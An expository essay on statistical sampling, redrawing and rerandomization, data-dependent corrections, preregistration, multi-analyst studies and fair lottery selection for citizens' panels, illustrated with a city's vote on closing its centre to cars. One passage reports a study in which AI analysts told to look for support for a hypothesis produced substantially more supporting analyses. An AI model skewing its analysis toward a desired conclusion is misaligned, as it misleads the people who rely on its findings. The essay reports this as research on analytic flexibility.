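The sample matched the country well on the seven averages. It often matched poorly on other traits, and even on the seven, its spread of values differed from the country's. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used the case to argue against purposive selection, the practice of choosing a sample because it resembles the population.

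Neyman's main objection was that matching on one trait improves the estimate of another only if the two are related as the statistician assumes. Gini and Galvani's method needed a straight-line relation. Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate, one of their seven traits, for the Italian districts and found that the relation was far from straight. A statistician who has only the sample cannot test the assumption, so she cannot say how far off her estimate may be. With random sampling, she can state in advance how often the true value will fall outside her margin of error, whatever the population is like.

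Neyman also thought that 29 districts made a very small sample, however many people lived in them. He compared the method to staking £100 on a single even bet. A gambler who instead makes a hundred bets of £1 can be fairly sure of winning or losing no more than £15 or £20.

Neyman recommended stratified random sampling, in which the statistician divides the population into groups and draws at random within each. For a survey of Polish workers, he had advised splitting the country into 113 groups and drawing 1,621 small districts out of 123,383. He wrote that this advice would have been justified even if chance had then produced a bad sample, because he could calculate beforehand how large an error to expect and how rarely a larger one would occur. This is how one defends an imperfect procedure in Rawls's sense. According to Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, most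 national statistical offices came to accept Neyman's view, though other methods stayed in wide use elsewhere.

The statistician Frank Yates noticed another problem with deliberate matching. People who select for balance tend to pick units close to the average, so the sample varies less than the population does. A panel of typical residents could have the right average age but nobody under 25 or over 80. Langel and Tillé describe Yates's method for combining balance with chance, which starts from a random sample and compares each member in turn with a newly drawn candidate, replacing the member only if that improves the balance. Statisticians have since developed several ways of drawing samples that are both balanced and random.

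### Drawing again after an unlucky lottery

An organiser who keeps the lottery can still get an unlucky draw. Ronald Fisher, a leading advocate of random assignment in experiments, faced the same problem in farm trials. He often used a Latin square, a grid of plots in which each treatment appears once in every row and every column, and chose the square at random. In the summer of 1952, the American statistician Leonard Savage asked him what he would do if he drew a Knut Vik square, which has an especially regular pattern. Savage (1962), in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, reports that Fisher thought he would draw again, and that ideally someone should develop a theory that excluded regular squares from the start.

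The second half of that answer matters more for panels. If everyone agrees that some draws are unacceptable, the experimenter can exclude them before drawing. E. D. van Rest made this point when Savage told the story at a seminar, saying that the only reason to discard such a layout after the draw is that nobody had recognised the classification beforehand. On this account, Fisher's redraw repairs an incomplete rule, and does no harm as long as it concerns the layout and happens before any crop has grown.

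Savage was less comfortable. He imagined thirty animals that differ in age, colour, weight, variety, origin, temperament and length of hair. Almost any way of choosing fifteen of them might put nearly all the animals of one important kind on the same side. An experimenter who may object to any imbalance she notices will usually find one. Morgan and Rubin (2012), in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments*, quantify a similar worry. With ten unrelated background traits and the usual 5% test for each, a fair draw has a 40% chance of showing at least one "significant" difference between two groups. With twenty traits, the same formula gives 64%. An organiser who inspects twenty traits after an unwelcome vote will therefore usually find a "significant" imbalance in the panel, even if the lottery was fair.

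Morgan and Rubin's answer is to fix the objection in advance. In their procedure, which they call rerandomization, the researchers:

1. collect background data on everyone in the experiment;
2. write down a rule for which random assignments are acceptable;
3. divide the people at random into a treatment group and a control group;
4. check the rule and, if the assignment fails it, return to step 3;
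5. run the experiment with the first assignment that passes;
6. analyse the results by comparing them only with other assignments that would have passed.

Step 6 keeps the statistics valid, because the researchers could never have used the assignments they ruled out. The rule usually sets a maximum Mahalanobis distance, a single number that measures how far apart the two groups' averages are across all the traits. Later work, such as *Fast Rerandomization for Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments* (2026), still fixes the maximum in advance and focuses on faster ways to find assignments that meet it.

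The gain depends on how well the traits predict the outcome. Under Morgan and Rubin's assumptions, which include equal groups and a treatment that has the same effect on everyone, the variance of the estimated effect falls by the proportion

$$(1-v_a)\,R^2$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that the traits explain, and $v_a$ is the share of the original chance imbalance that remains after redrawing. If researchers accept only the best-balanced tenth of draws, redrawing removes about 95% of the variance in imbalance on two traits, but only about 62% on ten. With traits that explain 30% of the outcome, the variance of the estimate falls by about 28% in the first case and 19% in the second. Traits that have nothing to do with the outcome bring no gain at all. *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (2025) reviews several rules that give priority to some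 traits over others, and the choice among them is still a matter of judgment.

A redrawing rule can also introduce bias. Morgan and Rubin show that the simple comparison of averages stays unbiased if the two groups are equal in size and the rule would accept the same split with the groups swapped. They also construct an experiment with three people, so the groups cannot be equal in size. Every acceptable assignment gives an estimated effect of 1/2, although the true average effect is 1/3.

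Their theorems are about dividing people who are already in a study, so they do not carry over directly to choosing a panel from a city, but the discipline does. An organiser can publish a tolerance for age, district and education, draw 100 names, and draw again if they fall outside it. As long as she does this before the panel meets, its votes cannot influence her decision to redraw.

Redrawing may change each resident's chance of a seat. Take five people aged 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, whose average age is 50, and draw two of them. In a plain lottery, each has a 40% chance. If the organiser redraws until the pair's average age is exactly 50, only two pairs are acceptable, 20 with 80 and 40 with 60. The 50-year-old can never serve, despite being exactly the average age. Larger panels and looser tolerances shrink this effect, but it matters if the city promised everyone an equal chance.

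Computer scientists have looked for lotteries that avoid bad panels while still giving everyone an equal chance of selection. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) point out that a uniform lottery, which makes every possible panel equally likely, will sometimes pick the worst one. They study an existing method, Fair Greedy Capture, which keeps individual chances equal and limits how bad a decision any panel it selects can make. The organiser must know the relevant traits of everyone in the pool to use it. Neither this method nor redrawing names helps when people decline, so most organisers also set quotas for those who accept.

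### Repeating until the answer changes

Once the panel has voted, drawing again means repeating the whole process. Suppose that 45% of a city's adults would vote yes under the panel's conditions, that the draw is fair and everyone attends, and that the 100 members decide by majority, with a tie counting as no. If members vote independently, the chance of a mistaken yes is

$$\sum_{j=51}^{100}\binom{100}{j}\,0.45^{\,j}\,0.55^{\,100-j}\approx 0.135$$

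A single panel therefore gives the wrong answer about 13% of the time.

Now suppose the organiser wants a yes. She convenes up to five panels and stops at the first that votes yes. She fails only if all five vote no, which has a probability of 0.865⁵, or about 0.48, so she gets her yes about 52% of the time. Although each panel is drawn and run correctly, her procedure is slightly worse than a coin toss at reporting what the city would decide. Even one extra panel after a no would raise the error rate from 13.5% to about 25%.

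If she instead holds all five panels and pools the 500 votes, she needs at least 251 yes votes to declare a yes. She should expect 225 on average, so she reaches 251 only about 1% of the time. The same five panels could produce a yes under one method and a no under the other, depending on whether the no votes stay in the count.

| Rule | Chance of a yes if true support is 45% | Chance of a yes if true support is 55% |
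|---|---|---|
| One panel of 100 | 13% | 82% |
| Stop at the first yes, within five panels | 51% | over 99.9% |
| Hold five panels and follow the majority of panels | 2% | 95% |
| Hold five panels and pool all the votes | 1% | 99% |
| Pool the votes so far after each panel, and stop at the first yes majority, within five panels | 17% | over 99% |

The one merit of stopping at the first yes, shown in the right-hand column, is that the organiser almost never misses a majority in favour of the closure. Someone who considers a mistaken no far worse than a mistaken yes might therefore choose this rule, if she announced it first. But pooling five panels does almost as well when most of the city wants the closure, and far better when it doesn't.

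Under the last rule in the table, the organiser keeps every vote but checks the running total after each panel and stops as soon as it favours her. Her error rate is 17%, higher than that of a single panel. Repetition reduces error only if the organiser counts every run and either fixes the number of runs beforehand or requires a larger majority to compensate for the repeated checks.

These figures assume that members vote independently, but people who have spent two weekends talking to each other do not. If they sit at ten tables of ten, and votes at the same table have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the result grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and 100 members provide about as much information as 53 independent voters. The chance of a mistaken yes rises under all three rules, to roughly 21% for one panel, 69% for the first yes in five and 5% for five panels pooled, but the ranking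 of the rules stays the same.

Pooling also does not reduce bias. If 52% of the typical panel in this city is in favour but only 45% of the public is, one panel gives the wrong answer about 62% of the time, and five pooled panels do so about 80% of the time.

### How large one panel should be

In this arithmetic, pooling five panels of 100 is the same as holding one panel of 500. The organiser could therefore work out at the outset how many members she needs, and perhaps never have to consider a re-run. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) work out this number for several kinds of decision in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*. They adopt Fishkin's target, which is the decision the public would reach after deliberating.

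One of their results concerns outlier panels, whose decisions land far from the best one. Imagine a city choosing a site for a clinic. Each resident has an ideal spot and bears a cost equal to the clinic's distance from it. The best site is the one with the lowest average distance for the whole city, and OPT stands for that average. The panel picks the site with the lowest total distance for its own members. Brustle and colleagues prove that, for any number $T$ greater than 2, the panel's site will be within $T$ × OPT of the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the panel has

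$$k=\frac{2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{T^2}{4(T-1)}\right)}$$

members. If the best site is on average 1 kilometre from residents' ideal spots, a panel of 51 will choose a site within 3 kilometres of it at least 95% of the time, and a panel of 79 will do so at least 99% of the time. The size of the city does not enter the formula, so the same 51 members would serve a town or a country. With twelve members, the size of a traditional jury, the 95% guarantee holds only for sites within about 5.4 kilometres.

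The formula also applies when distance isn't physical, as in a yes/no vote. If "no" is at 0, "yes" is at 1, and 45% of residents favor yes, the best decision is no. The average distance from it is 0.45, and the wrong decision is 1 unit away, about 2.2 times OPT. For a $T$ just below that, the formula requires nearly 600 members to keep the risk of a mistaken yes to 5%. The binomial calculation gives about 250 or 270, because the theorem's higher figure has to cover every possible arrangement of residents. A panel of 100 is too small on either figure. A modest panel can protect a city against a very unrepresentative decision, but not against choosing the less popular side when opinion is closely divided. As opinion approaches an even split, $T$ approaches 2, where Brustle and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails.

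The number of members a panel needs also depends on the kind of question. Caragiannis and colleagues show that when a panel chooses from a list of options, the size needed for a nearly optimal choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from 10 options to 100 adds about as many members as going from 100 to 1,000. When a panel divides a budget, Brustle and colleagues find that the size must grow faster, roughly in proportion to the number of projects, and that halving the tolerated error about quadruples the required size.

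All these guarantees assume that the organiser draws uniformly from the whole population and that everyone she draws takes part. The clinic result also assumes that the panel chooses the site that is best for its own members and that their ideal spots stay fixed. An organiser whose invitations mostly go unanswered therefore cannot use the formula to decide that 51 members are enough. Brustle and colleagues leave quotas for later work.

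## Re-analysis experiments and studies of rules fixed in advance

The error rate of an organiser who stops at the first yes is easy to calculate because her rule is explicit. Most organisers who correct a result have no such rule. They see the vote, look into whatever seems odd, and do what seems sensible. To calculate their error rate, we would have to know what they would have done after a different vote. Researchers have the same difficulty with their own data, and have studied it by giving the same data to many analysts and by comparing studies whose authors fixed their plans in advance with those whose authors did not.

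### Four ways to choose an analysis

The standard account of the problem comes from Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, who distinguish four ways of getting from data to a result. In their notation, $y$ is the data, $T$ is the test, and $\varphi$ stands for the choices an analyst makes along the way, such as whom to exclude and which traits to adjust for. Each has a counterpart in the city's vote on closing its centre to cars:

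1. There is only one test to run, $T(y)$. The city counts the 100 votes and the majority wins.
2. The analyst could run several tests but picks one before seeing the data, $T(y;\varphi)$. The city announces before the first weekend that it will weight the votes by car ownership, and then does so.
3. The analyst runs a single test, but would have run a different one on different data, $T(y;\varphi(y))$. This is an outcome-dependent correction: the organiser weights by car ownership only because the 58 to 42 vote made her check the membership list.
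4. The analyst runs many tests and reports the best result, $T(y;\varphi_{\text{best}}(y))$. The organiser tries weights for age, district, income, education and car ownership, and publishes the version she likes.

Gelman and Loken's main point is that a single analysis chosen in light of the data can mislead in the same way as trying every weight and publishing the favourite. Most people would call the second practice cheating, but an analyst who runs only one analysis has done nothing she would recognise as wrong. Gelman and Loken regret having called the problem "fishing", because researchers who know that they ran only one analysis assume that the criticism doesn't apply to them. To answer it, these researchers would have to show that they would have run the same analysis on other data.

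It is fair to judge the organiser by what she would have done after a different vote, because a margin of error describes how a procedure performs over many possible samples, and her way of choosing a correction is part of the procedure. Suppose that 48% of the city's adults would vote yes under the panel's conditions. Half of all panels have too few car owners, which raises the yes vote to 54%, and half have too many, which lowers it to 42%. The organiser expects a no, so she checks the membership only after a yes. She therefore corrects the 54% votes perfectly, to 48%, but leaves the 42% votes uncorrected.

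Every correction she makes is accurate, and her results are closer to the truth on average than if she had corrected nothing. But they average 45%, while uncorrected panels would have averaged 48%. She has introduced a bias against the closure by correcting only the errors on one side. If she had checked every panel, each would have reported 48%.

*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), the published version of Gelman and Loken's paper, gives an example from psychology. In 2013, two teams published studies in the same journal on how women's behaviour changes over the menstrual cycle. One looked at voting and the other at wearing red or pink. The teams used different rules for excluding data and compared different days of the cycle. One reported an effect across all women, while the other reported a difference between single and married women. Each team's chosen comparison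 gave a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Gelman and Loken accept that neither team tried many comparisons in search of a significant one.

A re-run under fixed rules can expose such a result. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found that political extremists were more likely to see shades of grey as black or white. Before publishing, they collected a large new sample and analysed it using a plan they had already written. They had a 99% chance of another significant result if their first estimate was right, but the new data showed no sign of the effect.

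The problem is smaller when the result is lopsided. If the city's panel had voted 90 to 10 for the closure and all ten opponents owned cars, weighting by car ownership would have reduced support only to 85%. Data-dependent choices do the most damage to close votes on small panels, which organisers are also most tempted to correct.

### Five estimates from one Florida poll

In September 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave four groups of analysts the raw answers of 867 Florida voters and asked each group to estimate the presidential race. He compared their estimates with one from the newspaper's own pollster. Gelman, who was in one of the groups, reports in *Trump +1 in Florida* that the five estimates were Clinton +4, Clinton +3, Clinton +1, Clinton +1 and Trump +1. The 5-point spread came from decisions about who was likely to vote and how to weight the respondents, not from sampling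 error, since everyone used the same data.

Gelman at first found the spread surprisingly large, but then thought it less dramatic. The standard deviation of the five estimates was about 2 points on the gap between the candidates, or about 1 point on either candidate's share. Sampling error alone gives a poll of 867 people a margin of error of nearly 7 points on the gap. The analysts' choices added further uncertainty that no published margin of error included.

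Gelman's group was the outlier because it adjusted for party registration. The sample contained more registered Democrats than the group expected among Florida's voters, based on the 2012 election and likely changes since then. Trump won the state by 1.2 points, so the outlying estimate was the closest of the five, and an organiser who discarded results that disagreed with the rest would have lost the most accurate one. In *Explanations for that shocking 2% shift*, written just after the election, Gelman admitted that he had not taken the estimate too seriously at the time because it was only one poll.

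The Florida exercise is therefore evidence that expert judgment can reduce error, because the group had a specific reason to think the sample was unbalanced and the answer could later be checked against the election result. But one of five estimates had to come closest, and opinion may have moved after September. According to AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023), about 13% of Florida's voters decided in the final week, and they favoured Trump by 17 points. If they had been evenly divided before, their decisions shifted the race by about 2 points, enough to turn a true Clinton +1 into Trump's actual margin, so the two analysts who estimated Clinton +1 may have been right about September.

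### Eight points from weighting alone

Before the 2024 election, the political scientist Josh Clinton repeated the exercise on his own in *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions* (2024). He weighted one national survey from October in several ways that a pollster could defend. After he removed undecided voters and people with missing demographic data, 1,718 respondents remained.

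| How he weighted the answers | Harris's lead over Trump, in points |
|---|---|
| No weights | 6.0 |
| Demographics of the 2016 electorate | 7.3 |
| Demographics of the 2020 electorate | 9.0 |
| Demographics of the 2022 electorate | 8.8 |
| 2020 demographics and Pew's figures for party support | 3.9 |
| 2020 demographics and Gallup's figures for party support | 0.9 |
| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, assuming 5% new voters | 5.2 |
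| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, assuming 15% new voters | 6.7 |

Adjusting for how likely each person was to vote changed these figures by less than half a point. The demographic weights all helped Harris, partly because half the respondents were women, compared with 53% of the 2020 electorate. Weights for party helped Trump, because 40% of the respondents called themselves Democrats and only 31% Republicans. A pollster who weighted by party still had to choose between two respected sources. Pew had Democrats one point ahead of Republicans, while Gallup had Republicans three points ahead. Harris's lead was three points smaller with Gallup's figures than with Pew's.

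A panel organiser who weights by car ownership has the same problem if the city's records and a household survey disagree about how many adults own cars. She therefore has to name both the trait and the source of the population figures in advance.

Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points, so all of the weighted estimates were wrong about who was ahead, although some opinions may have changed in the last three weeks of the campaign. A set of reasonable analyses can all miss the true result. Josh Clinton points out that all weighting assumes respondents have the same opinions as similar people who did not respond. If independents who supported Trump were less willing to take surveys, giving independents more weight would make the poll less accurate.

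### When polls agree with each other

*An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, published in October 2025 by AAPOR, the pollsters' professional association, covers 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign. They missed the final margin by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. AAPOR found no single method that ensured accuracy. Polls that weighted by the party people said they supported did slightly better than others, though the firms that did this also had other practices in common. Polls that weighted by official party registration sometimes did worse, even though that adjustment had produced the best Florida estimate in 2016, so a method that improves accuracy in one election may not do so in another.

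The review also examined why the 2024 poll results were so close together. In battleground states, the standard deviation of poll margins within a state was 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Some observers suspected herding, in which pollsters adjust or withhold results that differ from other polls. Herding makes polls agree without making them more accurate, and it is an outcome-dependent correction because a pollster whose first result matched the others would have left it alone.

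AAPOR tested for herding by comparing each poll with the average of other polls from the week before its release and the week after. If a pollster copies others, her results will be closer to the earlier polls, which she could see, than to the later ones. AAPOR found no such pattern overall, and only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier ones. But the review did not include results that firms never released.

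A more innocent explanation is that pollsters now weight in similar ways. To check this, AAPOR reweighted the raw data from dozens of polls. Before weighting, the polls overstated the Democratic margin by 8.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Weighting them all by the same demographic traits reduced the average error to 5.5 points and the standard deviation to 4.0. Where respondents had also reported their 2020 vote, weighting by that as well cut the average error to 3.4 points but left the spread about the same. Using a common method that took no account of the election result brought the polls closer together, but they were still wrong in the same direction. Three panels that a city recruits and weights in the same way could agree for the same reason.

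Past votes are a powerful trait to weight by because most people vote the same way again, but a pollster who forces her sample to match the last electorate may miss a real change. For a panel, the closest equivalent is what members thought of the closure when they were invited. If the organiser knows that 40% of the city favoured it then, she can weight the members so that their original opinions match that figure and still see from their final votes how many changed their minds. Weighting the final votes to match the 40% would instead erase any effect of the two weekends.

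### Many analysts, one dataset

Pollsters can check their estimates against the election result. Most research has no such check, so disagreement among analysts is often the only visible sign of how much their choices affect the findings.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the broadest test so far, a project led by Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland that covered 100 published studies. They picked one claim from each study and gave the original data to at least five independent analysts, who tested the claim as they thought best. The 457 analysts carried out 504 re-analyses. Only 34% of these produced an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% produced one within 0.2. The conclusions were more stable. Of the re-analyses, 74% supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the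 opposite. In 34 of the 100 studies, all the analysts agreed with the original claim.

Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to agree with the original results, and studies with larger samples were no more robust. A city that doubles its panel reduces sampling error, but the choice of weights may be just as open to dispute. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, where analysts usually have more choices to make.

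Five analysts per study are too few to find every reasonable approach. They had also seen the published paper, which may have led some to copy its method and others to look for a different answer. The re-analyses found smaller effects on average, which could mean that the original authors favoured large effects, that the new analysts favoured small ones, or both.

A project like this cannot measure how much analysts' wishes affect their results, because nobody can randomly assign wishes to human analysts. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did so with AI models in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They ran 4,946 complete analyses of three datasets, using four language models and five sets of instructions. Some instructions described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others asked the model to look for analyses that supported it. A separate AI reviewer then rejected invalid analyses.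 Describing the hypothesis differently had a modest effect. But the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the instructions that most strongly encouraged a search for support than under the most sceptical ones.

The reviewer rejected 57% of the analyses written under the strongest encouragement and 21% of those written under the sceptical instructions, so checking helped. But the instructions still shifted the conclusions of the analyses that passed. Similarly, an outside statistician asked to approve a city's correction can confirm that weighting by car ownership is reasonable, but she cannot tell from the weights alone whether the organiser would have chosen them after a different vote.

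### What happens when researchers fix their rules in advance

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry before they see their data. Medical researchers adopted it early. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did.

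The researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to name their main outcome in advance, so they could no longer measure several outcomes and call the most successful one the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one, so nearly half might have reported success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

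Kaplan and Irvin do not conclude that registration caused the decline. Every early trial was unregistered and every late one registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care had improved, making it harder to show a benefit from a new treatment, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for the several rival explanations they considered, such as more frequent comparison with active drugs instead of placebos, but they could not rule out causes they had not measured.

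*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found, by contrast, that reports of registered trials of new cancer drugs were just as likely to favour the new drug as reports of unregistered ones. One possible reason is that companies registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

Registered reports are a stricter arrangement in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

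The difference is too large to be chance, but it has several possible causes. A registered report prevents authors from choosing their analysis after seeing the results, and it also prevents journals from rejecting dull findings, so the comparison cannot separate these effects. Researchers may also prefer the format when they doubt that a hypothesis is true. None of these comparisons measures accuracy directly, since a fall in positive results could come from more honest analysis or from less promising ideas. A city that runs panels needs to commit to publishing the result as well as to a method of calculating it, because otherwise it can follow its weighting rule and still withhold the results it dislikes.

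Researchers also often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 38 plans behind the first papers to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They excluded 11 because they could not identify the final plan or because it lacked basic details. In the remaining 27 studies, the researchers followed their plan completely in 2 and disclosed every departure in 1. In the other 24, they made at least one departure that they did not fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis, the exclusion rules or the number of participants.

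Some departures were trivial, as when one team planned to recruit 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and reported it. Other departures, such as adding new reasons for excluding people, gave researchers room to influence the result. Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so they were less likely to count departures from vague plans. Similarly, if a city promises only to "weight the votes as appropriate", nobody can show that it broke its promise.

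A departure from a plan does less harm if the person making it cannot see which result it favours. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychology study with a registered plan, the analyst worked on data that hid the real results, and he fixed an inconsistency in the plan before he saw them. Similarly, if the vote count stays sealed while the organiser checks the membership list, she could correct a mistake in her weighting plan without knowing whether the correction helps the closure.

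### When a fixed rule is a bad rule

An organiser who keeps to her plan may still go wrong if the plan itself is flawed. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) complain that reformers recommend new scientific practices without first proving when they work. The paper's simulations show that researchers who repeat a study with the wrong statistical model can get the same false result almost every time. In one simulated dataset, the true strength of a relationship is 20, but a model that mishandles measurement error estimates it at between 7.9 and 12.4 with 95% confidence. Registering that model in advance would not have improved the estimate.

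The city could likewise commit to weighting by age and then find that its panel has the right ages but far too few car owners. If the panel is an estimate, ignoring the imbalance means publishing a figure that the organiser has good reason to think is wrong. Gelman argues in *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) that preregistration is "a floor, not a ceiling", so researchers should do everything they planned and then anything else that seems useful. The organiser could publish the age-weighted result as promised, along with a second result weighted by car ownership and a note that she added it after the vote, so that readers know she could not have chosen the first to suit herself.

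Gelman goes further and argues that forking paths are good and that the mistake is to pick just one. He describes a line of fertility research in which scientists had five ways to measure fertility, three ways to define the start of a cycle, and several other choices, which together made 168 analyses possible. Running all of them, which is called multiverse analysis, shows whether a finding depends on a few particular choices. For the city, this would mean publishing the level of support for the closure under every reasonable set of weights. If support ranged from 52% to 60%, the argument about weights would hardly matter, but a range of 44% to 58% would show residents that the panel had not settled the question.

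This is a better way to report an estimate than a single corrected figure, but someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that there is no "correct" multiverse, that many weak alternatives can hide a real effect, and that a large set of results gives a dishonest analyst more to choose from. An organiser who dislikes a clear yes could add enough analyses with far-fetched weights to make the result look uncertain. A list of possible choices can also be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 choices made by their AI analysts into a fixed list of categories, about a third did not fit, and in one case a choice outside the list changed the conclusion.

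A council also cannot decide whether to close a street from a multiverse alone. If it has promised to act on the majority, and half the weighted results are above 50% and half below, it needs a rule for turning them into a decision. It could use the middle result or one main analysis, but it has to choose before the vote. Reporting many analyses therefore adds to precommitment but can replace it only where the panel just gives advice.

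### What a panel would have to fix in advance

*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* recommends that the organisers of such projects register in advance how they will process and report everyone's results. A city could do the same for its panel. Its published protocol would have to specify:

- whether the vote is advice, a decision, or an estimate of what the city's adults would decide, and under what conditions;
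- how the lottery works, which imbalances will lead to a new draw before the first weekend, and how the city will fill empty seats;
- who will speak to the members, what they will read and how long they will deliberate;
- which traits the organiser will weight by, which population figures she will use, and how much any one vote can count;
- which breaches of the rules void the result, and who judges them without having seen the vote;
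- what would lead to a second panel, how many panels there can be, and how the city will combine their votes;
- which results the city will publish, whatever they are, including the raw count;
- who may depart from the protocol, and how they must record it.

Any detail missing from the rules may be filled in by someone who has seen the vote. According to *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, a good plan preferably includes the analysis code and an invented dataset to try it on. The city could invent two votes, one 58 to 42 for the closure and the other 58 to 42 against it, and publish how its rules would treat each. If the rules called for a review of the membership list after the first but not the second, residents could object before anyone had voted.

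The panel would not be a pure procedure even if the city followed such a protocol exactly. If the city weights votes by car ownership to learn what all its adults would decide, the weighted result can be wrong about that, no matter how early the city chose the weights.

A protocol lets residents check that the city followed the procedure it promised, but two councils could use the same protocol for different purposes. One might adopt the weights as a fair way to divide votes between car owners and others, and accept the weighted majority as final. Another might adopt the same weights to estimate public opinion. If a later survey showed that the car owners who declined the invitation supported the closure much more than those who accepted, only the second council would have to conclude that its panel had given the wrong answer.

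## Tests on real panels: selecting members and repeating discussions

An organiser can avoid many arguments over weights by balancing the panel before it meets, and researchers have used the records of real assemblies to test how well this works. Repeating the discussion is harder to test, and the evidence comes from mock juries and the small groups inside deliberative polls.

### From invitation to panel

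Organizers of a civic lottery usually begin by sending thousands of invitations, but typically only 2 to 5% of people are willing to take part, according to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (sortition is the choice of decision-makers by lot). Those who accept form a pool of volunteers. Flanigan and Volić (2026) note in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that a simple lottery among these volunteers would probably produce a panel older and better educated than the public.

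The organiser therefore sets quotas, which are lower and upper limits on the number of members from each group. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, for example. If $n_g$ is the number of members from group $g$, and $\ell_g$ and $u_g$ are the limits for that group, a permitted panel fills every seat and has

$$\ell_g\le n_g\le u_g\quad\text{for all } g$$

The final lottery picks one of the permitted panels. As with rerandomization in experiments, the organiser says beforehand which draws are unacceptable.

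Quotas usually give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose eight graduates and two non-graduates volunteer for four seats, and the quotas require two of each. Both non-graduates are certain of a seat, while the average graduate has a 25% chance. Without quotas, a simple lottery would give everyone a 40% chance. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) point out that no selection method can equalize these chances under quotas when the pool is skewed relative to the panel.

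Giving volunteers unequal chances of selection can make residents' overall chances more equal. If graduates are twice as likely to accept an invitation, their advantage disappears when each graduate volunteer is half as likely as other volunteers to get a seat. In 2020, Flanigan and colleagues proposed selecting each volunteer with a probability inversely proportional to her estimated chance of accepting. This amounts to reweighting the panel before it meets, and like other reweighting, it assumes that volunteers resemble people with similar characteristics who did not volunteer.

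### LEXIMIN and the public draw

Most assemblies have several overlapping quotas, and it can be very hard to work out whether any panel meets them all. Older selection programs chose members one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to make the quotas harder to meet later. They usually found a valid panel, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, introduced a method called LEXIMIN that sets those chances directly. It finds the lottery over permitted panels that gives the unluckiest volunteer the highest possible chance of a seat. If several lotteries do this equally well, it prefers the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on. No computer could list every permitted panel, so the program:

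1. starts with a few permitted panels and finds the fairest lottery over them;
2. searches for another permitted panel that would make the lottery fairer;
3. adds that panel and repeats the calculation until no further panel would help;
4. draws one panel from the final lottery.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, an older program that the Sortition Foundation in the UK had been using, on the pools of ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. LEGACY gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen a chance of at most 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. In nine of the ten pools, LEGACY left some volunteers with almost no chance, typically people with many traits that were overrepresented in the pool. An organiser who checked only whether each panel met its quotas would not have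 noticed this.

LEXIMIN therefore improves the procedure without relying on any standard for how a panel should vote. The comparison covers only who gets a seat, so it cannot show whether fairer lotteries lead to different decisions. Caragiannis and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had done little to explore whether assemblies' decisions reflect their populations' preferences.

Software also makes it easy for an organiser to redraw in private until she likes the names, and each panel she drew would meet the quotas. According to Flanigan and Volić, people used Panelot, a free website that hosts these methods, to draw 1,071 assemblies on 294 days in 2024 and 2025.

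A public lottery prevents this. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits live from lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many panels she was on, so someone on 60 of them knew she had a 6% chance of being selected. Flanigan and colleagues found that the conversion caused no meaningful loss of fairness in this case.

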